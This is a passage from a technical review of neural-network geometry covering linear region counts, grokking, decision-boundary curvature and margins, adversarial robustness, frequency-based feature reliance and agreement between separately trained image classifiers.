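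One reason for the difference may be that a switch count treats all boundaries alike. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) finds that neighbouring regions can become more similar as networks grow and overfitting declines, so a dense set of regions may still describe an almost linear function. It concludes that density is an unreliable measure of complexity for large trained networks. In *Grokking as Simplification*, Liu, Zhong and Tegmark propose a generalised region count called the linear mapping number. They report that it is roughly linearly related to test loss as the network simplifies before generalising.

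Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, studied networks that learn without labels, for example by giving similar representations to two altered copies of an image. They trained the same encoder for 100 epochs (passes through the data) with each of seven methods and used SplineCam to count the regions on a slice through three images from different classes. The first three methods in the table use labels.

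| Method | MNIST accuracy (%) | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy (%) | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 88.0 | 12,817 | 80.1 | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | 85.3 | 7,365 | 82.0 | 41,413 |
| SupCon | 85.6 | 11,349 | 80.7 | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | 83.5 | 4,297 | 75.7 | 8,080 |
| MoCo | 66.4 | 8,731 | 70.9 | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | 79.2 | 3,653 | 75.2 | 10,731 |
| BYOL | 67.7 | 3,730 | 76.4 | 20,946 |

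Muthivhi and van Zyl emphasise that some self-supervised methods, most clearly SimCLR on MNIST, come close to supervised accuracy with far fewer regions. Across the seven methods in the table, however, more regions tend to go with higher accuracy on both datasets. The rank correlation is about 0.6, but seven methods are too few to establish a trend.

It is also unclear whether the late fall occurred in their supervised networks, because the text describes a rapid rise followed by a slight decline from about epoch 20, while a figure caption gives the opposite order. According to the text, networks trained with SimSiam and BYOL, the two methods that learn without contrasting different images, gained a few regions, which then slowly merged.

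A very low number of regions can be a warning sign that a network is learning to give every image the same representation. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a part of SimSiam that prevents this, only about 5% of the initial regions remained after 150 steps. The spread of the representations, which is usually used to detect the problem, began to decline steadily only at around step 400.

A similar drop can occur when a network fails to fit its training data. In *The Evolution of the Interplay Between Input Distributions and Linear Regions*, Qi and Wei (2023) trained networks on points in a square and counted every region in the square. The table shows the results for three hidden layers of 32 units. Random labels follow no rule, so the network can only memorise them.

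| Training data | Epochs | Regions before | Regions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 random labels | 50,000 | 1,151 | 4,212 |
| 2,000 random labels | 50,000 | 1,154 | 1,953 |
| 10,000 random labels | 50,000 | 1,152 | 35 |
| Two interlocking crescents | 100 | 1,151 | 1,725 |
| Five nested classes | 100 | 1,154 | 2,505 |

The number of linear regions collapsed when the network was trained on 10,000 random labels and failed to fit them. *Expressivity Saturation* (2026) reports a similar collapse with 5,000 and 10,000 random labels. The count rose overall on the two structured datasets. These results don't contradict region migration, because the count over the whole square can rise while density near the data falls. But they show that we can't treat a falling count as a sign of generalisation without also checking how well the network fits its training data.

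### Does migration cause generalisation?

Humayun and colleagues claim that the rearrangement of the regions causes grokking. Their main evidence is that the second fall always came before the delayed gain in their experiments. The fall is therefore a useful predictor in those settings, but a third change, such as shrinking weight norms, could produce both the fall and the gain.

Their results suggest that migration is neither sufficient nor necessary for generalisation. Migration still took place when they trained on random labels, even though no rule could generalise to new examples, and it happened later as the number of labels grew. Networks with batch normalisation routinely classify new images well, yet the one in the ImageNet experiment showed no sign of migration.

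Delayed generalisation doesn't require moving region boundaries either. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking can occur in ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on large weights and so has no region boundaries to move. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (2026) finds a related delay in a linear classifier, although it says this isn't grokking in its usual form. Boundary migration could still contribute to delayed generalisation in deep networks, but it can't explain every case.

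In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) intervened directly on grokking by adding a penalty on the Jacobian norm at the training examples. On MNIST with large starting weights, networks reached 85% test accuracy in about 7.6 times fewer steps with one common loss function and 1.7 times fewer with another. Keeping the norm high prevented grokking. In a transformer learning modular addition, the penalty sped up grokking only when the researchers also froze the input and output embeddings. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) later tested the penalty in fully connected networks on four tasks, including modular addition, and found that it accelerated grokking more than the other methods tested.

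These experiments are good evidence that the Jacobian norm affects when a network generalises. They are much weaker evidence about linear regions, because the norm can fall near the data without any region boundary moving away from the data.

*Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) came closer to manipulating region density. *Massive activations* are a handful of hidden values far larger than the rest. If a layer's weights on such a value are not too small, the value adds a large amount to each unit's sum and so moves the representation away from the unit's boundary. In a small GPT, setting the four largest activations to zero raised local complexity from 11.7 to 43.1 and reduced the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack from 59% to 2%. Zeroing four random activations hardly changed either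 figure. Zeroing the massive activations in a vision transformer and the language model Pythia 160M changed both measures in the same directions as in the small GPT.

The random control shows that these particular activations matter, but accuracy on unaltered text also fell, from 63% to 26%. The intervention damaged the model as a whole, so the loss of robustness may not have come from the extra boundaries.

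A better test would change the density of boundaries near the training data while keeping the Jacobian norm, weight norm and training accuracy as close as possible to those of a control network. It could start from the penalty that Lee and colleagues used to enlarge regions, with the sign reversed to keep boundaries close to the data. If the network still generalised at the usual time, the migration of boundaries away from the data would probably be only a side effect. If it generalised much later or not at all, the claim that migration causes generalisation would have far better support.

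## Decision boundaries: where they lie and how they bend

The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of inputs at which their logits are equal and no other logit is higher. The second condition matters when there are three or more classes. At an input with logits of 1, 1 and 3, the first two classes tie, but the network predicts the third class there and at all nearby inputs. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) combines both conditions by defining the boundary as the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can switch the prediction between $i$ and $j$.

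Region boundaries differ from decision boundaries. In the exclusive-or network, the region boundaries are the lines $s = 0$ and $s = 1$, where $s = x_1 + x_2$, and the decision boundaries are $s = 0.5$ and $s = 1.5$. As $s$ increases past 1, the gradient reverses but the predicted class stays the same until $s = 1.5$, where it changes without any change in the affine map.

Region boundaries can still gather near a decision boundary during training, as they did in the MNIST network of the previous section. In their work on SplineCam, Humayun and colleagues saw something similar in a network trained to output a point's distance from the surface of a model rabbit. The network's decision boundary is the surface itself, where the output is zero, and many units in the deeper layers had boundaries close to it.

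### Flat pieces joined at region boundaries

Inside one linear region, the logits of the two classes are $a_i \cdot x + c_i$ and $a_j \cdot x + c_j$, so they tie where

$$(a_i - a_j) \cdot x + (c_i - c_j) = 0$$

If the templates $a_i$ and $a_j$ differ, this is a hyperplane perpendicular to $a_i - a_j$. The decision boundary is therefore flat inside the region and can bend only where it crosses into another region.

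In their 2019 paper on power diagrams, Balestriero and colleagues point out that the decision boundary of a two-class network is the boundary that one extra unit would have at the output. It therefore bends for the same reason as the boundary of a second-layer unit. The earlier example with $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ had a second-layer unit that switched where $1 - h_1 - h_2 = 0$. If we use that sum as the output of a classifier,

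$$f = 1 - h_1 - h_2$$

the decision boundary is the same bent line, with corners at (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Balestriero and colleagues also give the angle $\theta$ between two adjacent pieces. If $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ are the gradients of $f$ on either side of the bend,

$$\cos\theta = \frac{|\alpha \cdot \alpha'|}{\lVert \alpha \rVert \, \lVert \alpha' \rVert}$$

At (1, 0) the gradients are (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), so the boundary bends by 45°. Rescaling the gradients doesn't change the angle, which means a network's output can be very steep while its decision boundary is almost flat.

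For a network with one hidden layer and perpendicular weight vectors, they conclude that the boundary bends more sharply where few units are on. If $n$ units are on and all affect the output equally strongly, turning on one more bends the boundary by an angle whose tangent is $1/\sqrt{n}$. The angle is 45° when $n = 1$ and about 6° when $n = 100$.

A boundary that looks smoothly curved therefore needs many regions. Humayun and colleagues trained two identical networks, one on a simple outline and the other on a convoluted outline from the same photograph. The network trained on the convoluted outline had much denser regions.

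Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, counted the decision boundary's flat pieces exactly for a network with $d$ inputs, one hidden layer of $d$ units and a single output. Except for special choices of weights, the boundary has $2^d - 2^m$ pieces. Here $m$ works out to be the number of hidden units whose output weight has the same sign as the output bias, since these units can only push $f$ further from zero. In the example above, both output weights are −1 and the bias is 1, so $m$ is 0 and the boundary has three pieces. If there is a boundary, $m$ is less than $d$, so at least half of the network's $2^d$ regions contain a piece of it. We therefore learn little about an input to such a network from finding that its region touches the decision boundary.

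Because the pieces are flat, SplineCam can trace the exact decision boundary on a two-dimensional slice and generate inputs that lie on it. Humayun and colleagues found that images on a clothing classifier's boundary between tops and trousers had features of both. Some images on the boundary between handwritten 2s and 3s clearly looked like 3s, which suggests that the boundary was in the wrong place.

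They also followed the boundary of a network learning to tell Egyptian cats from tabby cats. On the two slices they show, the boundary hardly moved between epochs 50 and 100, shifted suddenly between 100 and 150, and stayed almost still after 200.

### The margin

The *margin* of an input is its distance to the nearest decision boundary. The local affine map gives an estimate,

$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert}$$

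which is exact for the nearest boundary point on that map, provided the point lies in the same region as the input. At (0.8, 0.1) in the exclusive-or network, $f$ is 0.4 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the estimate is $0.4/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.283$. This is the true distance to $s = 0.5$.

The other decision boundary, $s = 1.5$, is $0.6/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.424$ away in the opposite direction. The local map doesn't show it, because on that map $f$ keeps rising as $s$ increases.

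The regions of an image classifier are so small that the estimate is rarely reliable. Researchers instead use *attacks*, algorithms that search for a small change to the input that alters the predicted class. The size of any successful change is an upper limit on the margin, since a better search might find a smaller one.

### Curvature and its sign

The margin gives the distance to one point on the boundary, and curvature describes the boundary's shape around that point. A plane that contains a given direction along the boundary and the line perpendicular to the boundary at that point cuts the boundary in a curve. The curvature in that direction is $1/r$, where $r$ is the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at the point. A flat boundary has zero curvature, and curvature increases as the radius shrinks.

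The *principal curvatures* are the boundary's curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions within it. The boundary curves most along the first direction, the second is the direction of greatest curvature among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. In a 3,072-dimensional space of images, the boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures.

Let $F = f_i - f_j$, where $i$ is the class of the input under study. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, give the curvature along a direction $v$ of length 1 within the boundary as

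$$\kappa = \frac{v^\top H v}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert}$$

where $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $F$. For example, suppose that a network predicts class $i$ inside a circle of radius $r$, with $F = r^2 - \lVert x \rVert^2$. On the circle the gradient has length $2r$ and $v^\top H v$ is −2, so the curvature is $-1/r$. Negative curvature therefore means that the boundary curls around the input, like the inside of a bowl. For an input outside the circle, the sign of $F$ flips and the curvature is $+1/r$, because the boundary bulges towards that input.

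*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that the curvature of a ReLU network's decision boundary is zero on every flat piece and undefined at every bend. Researchers therefore have to measure curvature over small finite steps or use a network with smoother units.

Fawzi and colleagues examined the decision boundaries of two small convolutional networks near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Most principal curvatures were close to zero, and the rest were negative more often than positive. The curved directions were partly shared between images. The researchers combined the most curved directions near 100 training images into a 200-dimensional subspace and found that the boundary near new images also curved along those directions. Adversarial changes had 60 to 64% of their length in this subspace, compared with 25% for random noise and about 10% for the difference between two images.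 So the networks were most easily fooled in directions where their boundaries were curved, although this doesn't show that curvature caused the weakness.

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for the full set of principal curvatures were wrong. One of them, which Fawzi and colleagues also give, takes the eigenvalues of

$$\frac{P H P}{\lVert \nabla F \rVert}, \qquad P = I - \nabla F \, \nabla F^\top$$

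The matrix $P$ should remove the component along the gradient, but it does so only if the gradient has length 1. A 2016 formula by Poole and colleagues divides the gradient by its length first. Paiton and colleagues tested both versions on spheres, where every principal curvature is $1/r$. In ten dimensions with a radius of 1, the average error was about 150 without the division, 0.1 with it, and nearly zero for their own method.

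These errors are less serious than they look. A surface in ten dimensions has nine principal curvatures, but both older formulas return ten values. On a sphere, nine of these are exactly right. The formula with the division gives zero for the tenth, and counting that as an error of 1 produces the average of 0.1. An extra zero would hardly matter among the 3,072 values for an image. Without the division, the extra value can be very large, and on less regular surfaces it can distort the others. Fawzi and colleagues say they computed the principal curvatures with the formula for a single direction, which is correct, so it is unclear how far this problem affects the 2017 results. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that earlier groups may have computed the right values in the cases they studied.

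### Nearby boundaries in many directions

Most earlier measurements covered only one or two directions at a time. Paiton and colleagues examined up to 50 directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. *Adversarial training* includes images altered to fool the network among the training examples.

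They search for the shortest change to an image that alters the predicted class and keeps every pixel within its valid range. They then search for the shortest such change perpendicular to the first, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on. The table gives ResNet-50's percentage accuracy against changes of a given length along the first and tenth directions.

| Length of change | Ordinary, 1st | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarial, 1st | Adversarial, 10th |
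|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 10.5 | 79.9 | 90.8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 65.4 | 87.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 36.3 | 73.6 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 17.3 |

A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 numbers, alters each by less than 1% of its range. In the ordinary network, a change of this length along any of the first ten directions was enough to change the class of every image. The changes became visible only beyond about the 50th direction in the ordinary network, and at about the 20th in the adversarially trained one.

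The boundary also stayed close between these directions. Paiton and colleagues sampled 100 random directions within each subspace and found that the distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions. However, they counted only directions whose boundary point was a valid image, which left out up to 60% of them in the ordinary network and up to 40% in the adversarially trained one. This exclusion probably makes the boundary look closer than it is on average.

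The results for handwritten digits were less striking. For more than 95% of the MNIST test images, the search found fewer than 30 directions. Many boundary points also lay outside the valid pixel range, possibly because MNIST pixels are mostly pure black or white.

This kind of search is *greedy*: it takes the best direction at each step without considering later steps, so it can miss a set of perpendicular directions that all reach a boundary nearby. At (0.8, 0.1) in the exclusive-or network, the shortest change runs diagonally to $s = 0.5$, a distance of 0.283. The only direction perpendicular to it runs parallel to both decision boundaries and never meets either, so the search stops with one direction. But lowering either $x_1$ or $x_2$ by 0.4 also reaches the boundary, and these two directions are perpendicular. In general, a flat boundary at distance $\delta$ can be reached along $k$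 perpendicular directions at a distance of $\sqrt{k}\,\delta$ each, but a greedy search finds only the shortest path to it.

Limits on pixel values aside, a search near a single flat boundary would have failed after the first direction. Since the search found 50, the boundary must bend around the images, or boundaries with several other classes must lie close by. Each step solves a difficult optimisation problem only approximately, so the search could have missed closer points, and the distances it found are upper limits on the true distances to the boundary.

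### What adversarial training changes

To measure curvature, Paiton and colleagues trained versions of the networks with ELU, a smoother relative of ReLU. The change hardly affected accuracy. They then computed the *shape operator*, a matrix whose eigenvalues are the principal curvatures, at boundary points in ten directions around each of 50 images. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures.

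Adversarial training flattened the boundary, both near adversarial examples and between pairs of test images. This effect was larger within the subspaces found by the search than within random ones. The boundary was also generally more curved within the found subspaces, which agrees with the earlier link between curved directions and vulnerability.

The average curvature tended to be negative in the ordinary networks, but the meaning of this sign is less certain. Paiton and colleagues describe positive curvature as the boundary bowing inward towards the input, and state that positive curvature at the nearest boundary point requires a radius larger than the distance to that point. That limit applies to a boundary that curls around the input, but the formula above gives such a boundary negative curvature. The finding that adversarial training flattens the boundary does not depend on the sign.

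The two ordinarily trained networks had very similar boundary distances. With adversarial training, the distances were larger in WideResNet-70-16 than in ResNet-50, but this gap was small compared with the effect of adversarial training itself. These comparisons are the main basis for the introduction's claim that training method matters more than architecture or test accuracy. The evidence on architecture is narrow, though, because both are residual networks, and a transformer or a fully connected network might well differ more. The curvature results for the larger network also come from only ten images and eight directions.

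One effect of adversarial training did depend on the architecture. The researchers recorded which classes lay across the boundary in each image's 50 directions and measured their variety by entropy, which is higher when the classes are more evenly mixed. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 but only six in WideResNet-70-16. For cats, it rose from 1.56 to 1.97 in ResNet-50 and fell from 1.53 to 1.41 in WideResNet-70-16. These results don't show a general shift towards placing cats mainly next to dogs and other animals, though we might expect one in networks that are harder to fool.

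### Explanations of adversarial examples

Several explanations of adversarial examples make claims about the boundary's shape. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy isolated pockets of input space, and in 2019 Yu and colleagues attributed them to sharp protrusions of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues take their results as evidence against both ideas and for the view that adversarial examples fill large, continuous parts of the space. If the boundary came near an image only in a few narrow spikes, most directions between the 50 would have missed it.

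An earlier experiment by Fawzi and colleagues also counts against isolated pockets. They looked for a continuous path between two inputs that an image classifier put in the same class, without leaving that class. In one test, they paired a real image with an image of something else, altered so that the network put it in the same class. They found a path for all 1,000 pairs. But the class regions were not convex. A straight line between two ordinary images with the same predicted class usually stayed in that class, but a random mixture of five or more such images usually fell outside it.

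"Large" is relative here. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions has only about 13% of its length in a given 50-dimensional subspace, so random noise could still be mostly harmless. The search also finds only where another class begins, not how far it extends, so the adversarial areas could be thin beyond the boundary.

Another explanation is that small changes are enough to cross the boundary because images have so many dimensions. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which the smallest change needed for a fixed rate of successful attacks fell steadily as image resolution rose. Dimension can't be the whole explanation, though, because adversarial training moves the boundary much further from the images without changing their dimension.

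*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) instead proposes superposition as the explanation for adversarial examples. Because the features overlap, small changes to many of them could add up to a large change in another. In toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, the paper reports only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. To support a causal claim about full-sized networks, researchers would need to change superposition directly and check whether the margin changes.

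Gorton and Lewis say that researchers have not agreed on a mechanism, and the boundary measurements do not settle the matter. Both many dimensions and overlapping features could put a boundary close to an image in many directions. The measurements also leave open whether flattening the boundary makes a network robust or merely accompanies it. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) likewise found flatter boundary cross-sections after further training on adversarial examples, but such training moves the boundary away at the same time. (What kinds of image feature lie along these directions is the subject of the next section.)

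### The volume of the boundary

Distance and curvature describe the boundary near particular points. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, instead estimate how much boundary a chosen part of the input space contains. This "volume" is a length in a two-dimensional input space and an area in a three-dimensional one. They expected networks with less boundary to be simpler and to generalise better.

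No one can add up the pieces of a boundary in thousands of dimensions, so they thicken it instead. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of all points within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the boundary, a formula published by Weyl in 1939 gives

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx 2\varepsilon \times \text{volume of the boundary}$$

One can sample random points and count how many lie within a given distance of a decision boundary. In the exclusive-or network, the two decision boundaries have a total length of 1.41 inside the square with opposite corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1), so about 2.8% of random points in the square are within 0.01 of a boundary.

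Burfitt and colleagues sampled 100,000 points from small cubes around the training images and another 100,000 from cubes around points where a straight line between training images of different classes crosses the decision boundary. They varied the rate of *dropout*, which randomly removes units during training to reduce overfitting, from 0 to 0.5 and trained ten networks at each setting.

In convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was usually lowest at or just below the dropout rate with the best test accuracy. On MNIST with the Adam optimizer, the volume was lowest at a rate of 0.3 and accuracy was highest at about 0.4. The boundary volume between classes mostly increased with dropout, even while accuracy was still improving. The paper's abstract describes boundary volume as inversely proportional to accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

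Burfitt and colleagues trained the convolutional networks for longer at higher dropout rates, so the changes in volume may be partly due to the longer training.

The results for fully connected networks were less stable. On MNIST, accuracy was best close to where the volume near the training images was lowest, but the volume between classes fell with dropout under one training algorithm and rose under another. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, accuracy was best where the volume between classes was highest. On CIFAR-10, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three dips in that volume, but the data were noisy. Burfitt and colleagues conclude that the best accuracy tends to occur at a turning point in one of the two volumes. This is weak evidence, because a peak or a dip in either volume would count, so some match is likely by chance.

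The way Burfitt and colleagues decide whether a point is close to the boundary is also a problem. They use a fast attack that takes a single step based on the gradient of the loss, and they count a point only if the attack succeeds, so their estimate is a lower limit. They observed that after long training, gradients far from the boundary could become so small that the attack stopped working, which would make the volume appear to shrink. The attack also limits the largest change to any one pixel, whereas Weyl's formula uses straight-line distance. They argue that the two distances differ by a nearly constant factor for randomly oriented flat boundaries, but training does not orient boundaries at random. Repeating the comparison with a stronger attack and the same training length for every dropout rate would show whether the dip in volume near the training images is real.

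## Which input features the decision boundary depends on

If a small change in one direction alters a network's prediction and a much larger change in another direction doesn't, the network seems to use the first direction and ignore the second. By this reasoning, the distance to the decision boundary in different directions should show which input features the network has learned to use.

The reasoning works for the exclusive-or network. From (0.8, 0.1), lowering either input by 0.4 reaches the decision boundary, but no move along (1, −1) does, and the network really does ignore that direction because it uses only the sum of its inputs. In general, if $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the margin within a set of directions $S$ is

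$$\frac{|f(x)|}{\lVert P_S w \rVert}$$

where $P_S w$ is the part of $w$ that lies in $S$. The margin is small when $S$ contains directions close to that of $w$.

### Scale and the choice of directions

Margins depend on the units of the inputs. If we record $x_1$ in units a tenth of the size and adjust the network's weights to match, its predictions stay the same, but the margin along $x_1$ rises from 0.4 to 4. A margin therefore means little until we compare it with how much the inputs vary in that direction. *The Latent Information Geometry of Jet Classification* (2026), a study of particle physics classifiers, standardises its features for this reason. In its toy problem of telling 1s from 7s, the angle of the vertical stroke was the dominant feature along the upper part of the decision boundary.

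The choice of directions also matters. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) trained a network with ten hidden layers on 100-dimensional data. One direction separated the two classes perfectly, and the other 99 contained only noise with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the median margin for this network and for logistic regression, a linear classifier.

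| Directions searched | Deep network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| The informative direction | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| All 99 noise directions | 12.4 | 38.3 |
| 3 random noise directions | 102.0 | 193.0 |
| 3 random directions out of all 100 dimensions | 27.9 | 12.1 |

Noise of this size has almost no effect on the predicted class, because it would practically never move an input by 12.4 in any one direction. But someone who searched only random directions would find no nearby boundary and could easily miss the one feature that decides the class.

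Scale also affects which features a network learns, and a network can make little use of an informative feature if its values are small. In another experiment, two features each separated the classes perfectly. One placed the classes on opposite sides of zero, and the other alternated between them every 10 units. When the size of the first feature was below 0.2, the network almost ignored it and used the alternating pattern. Above 0.5, the network used only the first feature. Test accuracy was 100% in both cases.

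### Margins by frequency

We don't know in advance which features matter in real images, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues measured margins in bands of *spatial frequency*. They used the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from gradual changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). For each band, they used an attack to search for the smallest change within that band that altered the predicted class.

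Networks trained on MNIST and ImageNet had small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10 the margins were much more even across frequencies, which the researchers took as a sign that the network used the whole spectrum.

However, photographs usually vary much more at low frequencies than at high ones, so a change of a given length is more unusual at high frequencies. Adjusting for this would strengthen the contrast on ImageNet but weaken the case that the CIFAR-10 network relies on fine detail. Better evidence of that reliance is that removing high frequencies from the test images reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network, a DenseNet-121, from 93% to 27%. The same filter reduced VGG-19's accuracy from 89% to 61%, so this reliance seems to vary between architectures.

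*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) searches the spectrum in stages for the frequencies a model relies on most for each class. A margin averaged over all classes would hide these class-specific frequencies. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) filters the images given to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and finds that removing either high or low frequencies can change the answer. Before the answer changed, the gap between its score and that of its closest rival shrank gradually.

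### Changing the training data

The margins measured at different frequencies show only a correlation between the data and the boundary. A convolutional network might have small margins at low frequencies whatever it is trained on, because of its architecture or the training algorithm. To test this, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. The small margins moved to high frequencies on both MNIST and ImageNet, whereas they should have stayed at low frequencies if the architecture or algorithm were responsible. The new pattern did not exactly mirror the old one.

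This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the researchers changed only the data. The MNIST comparison is cleaner than the ImageNet one, in which they compared their own network with a pretrained one whose training settings they did not know.

A network trained on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed had large margins at high frequencies, yet its accuracy on ordinary test images was only about 3 percentage points lower than an ordinary network's. An ordinary network changed in the same way after a few more epochs of training on the filtered images.

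In a related experiment, they trained a network on a mixture of images with only low frequencies and images with only high ones. It classified 57% of the high-frequency images correctly. After 30 more epochs on low-frequency images alone, its high-frequency margins had grown and its accuracy on high-frequency images had fallen to 10%, no better than guessing. When they brought back the high-frequency images, accuracy recovered to 59%. The network therefore kept its high-frequency boundaries only while they helped it classify the training data.

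The researchers conclude that features in the data cause the pattern of margins. I think this is right in broad terms, but swapping or removing frequencies changes both how much the images vary in each band and how much class information each band carries. The experiment with 99 noise directions separates these two factors, but only in synthetic data. For photographs, one could exchange high-frequency content between randomly chosen training images, which would preserve the variation but break its link with the labels. If the network's high-frequency margins grew even though the variation was preserved, class information would be the more likely cause.

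A frequency band can also be informative even when the margin in that band is large. A network trained on MNIST images with the low frequencies removed reached 98.7% accuracy, although networks trained on the original images make little use of the high frequencies that remain.

### Close boundaries in uninformative directions

A boundary can also be close in a direction that carries no information about the class. Suppose the exclusive-or network has a third input, $x_3$, that is always 0 during training. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to the input it multiplies, so the weights on $x_3$ stay at their random starting values. If both weights are 2, the network depends on $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_3$. It still classifies every training example correctly, but from (0.8, 0.1, 0) the decision boundary is only 0.2 away along $x_3$, compared with 0.4 along $x_1$.

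Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a general result of this kind. They assume that the data leave $\ell$ of the $d$ input dimensions unused and that only the first layer is trained. If $k$ of the $m$ hidden units are on, then with high probability the part of the output's gradient in the unused dimensions has a length of at least

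$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

If the dimensions the data leaves unused greatly outnumber the hidden units, a small change in them can alter the predicted class. Real images only roughly fit the assumption that some dimensions are unused, but 216 of the 3,072 dimensions in CIFAR-10 account for 95% of the variance.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on filtered CIFAR-10 images, where the margins grew in the directions that filtering had removed from the data. Weight decay may be part of the reason, since the CIFAR-10 networks were trained with it and Melamed and colleagues show that it can make a network more robust in such directions. It is probably not the whole reason, because a few extra epochs of training at a low learning rate would hardly shrink the weights. Convolutional networks also apply the same filters to every frequency, so they have no weights that belong only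 to the missing frequencies.

Superposition can have a similar effect. Suppose four inputs give evidence for four classes and the largest input determines the correct class, but the hidden layer has only two dimensions. One possible network has the logits

$$z_1 = x_1 - x_3, \quad z_2 = x_2 - x_4, \quad z_3 = x_3 - x_1, \quad z_4 = x_4 - x_2$$

At (1, 0.8, 0, 0), the network correctly predicts class 1. Raising $x_3$ to 0.3 leaves $x_1$ as the largest input but lowers $z_1$ to 0.7, while $z_2$ stays at 0.8. The network therefore switches its prediction to class 2, even though the only input that changed, $x_3$, is evidence for class 3.

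*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reported that vulnerability to attack rose with superposition, but left open how much this mattered in practice. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues tested the mechanism on tasks like the one above in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). The attacks they found closely matched the directions predicted from the overlap between features. With one hidden dimension per class, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

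They found signs of the same mechanism in vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made the model classify a truck as a car also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. On CIFAR-10, the overlap between class directions correlated strongly with such side effects when the narrow layer had two dimensions (0.89), but only weakly when it had ten (0.16). They conclude that superposition is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, but not necessary.

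Some directions in which the decision boundary is close carry information about the class. Gorton and Lewis cite a 2019 experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who altered images to make a network assign them to a chosen wrong class, then labelled them with that class. A network trained on these images still made correct predictions on ordinary ones. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition could explain this too, if the attacks contain interfering combinations of useful features. A small margin therefore shows only that the output is sensitive to a direction, and tests on the data are needed to tell whether that direction is informative.

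### Agreement between networks

If the data largely determine the boundary, networks trained separately on the same data should end up with similar boundaries. Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, in *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, tested this in 2022 on planes through three CIFAR-10 images. Their score is the percentage of points on such a plane that two networks classify alike, estimated from 500 planes with 2,500 points each. The table compares networks that differ only in their random seeds. (MLP-Mixer is an image classifier without convolution or attention.)

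| Architecture | Test accuracy (%) | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 95.3 | 83.7 |
| VGG-19 | 93.1 | 80.9 |
| MLP-Mixer | 82.0 | 66.5 |
| Vision transformer | 75.5 | 75.1 |

Convolutional networks of different designs had similar boundaries. The boundaries of fully connected networks, MLP-Mixers and vision transformers differed from these and from one another. The training algorithm also affected the boundaries. Agreement for ResNet-18 ranged from 79.8% to 87.2% across three algorithms.

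Somepalli and colleagues conclude that ResNet-18 and the vision transformer predict similar classes on test images despite having very different decision boundaries. But given the accuracies in the table, the two models must predict different classes for at least 19.8% of the test images. Some of the difference between their boundaries may be due to the transformer's lower accuracy.

The scores also include agreement that would occur by chance. For example, two networks with 90% accuracy would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of images even if their errors were unrelated. *Trivial or impossible* (2021) corrects for chance agreement when it compares the errors of different networks.

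Two networks can agree everywhere on a plane in input space without using the same features. If one classifier tests whether $x_1 > 0.5$ and another tests whether $x_2 > 0.5$, they agree everywhere on the line $x_1 = x_2$ but use different inputs. Similarly, blending an image of a frog into one of an aeroplane changes colour, shape and background together, so two networks could switch class at the same point while relying on different features.

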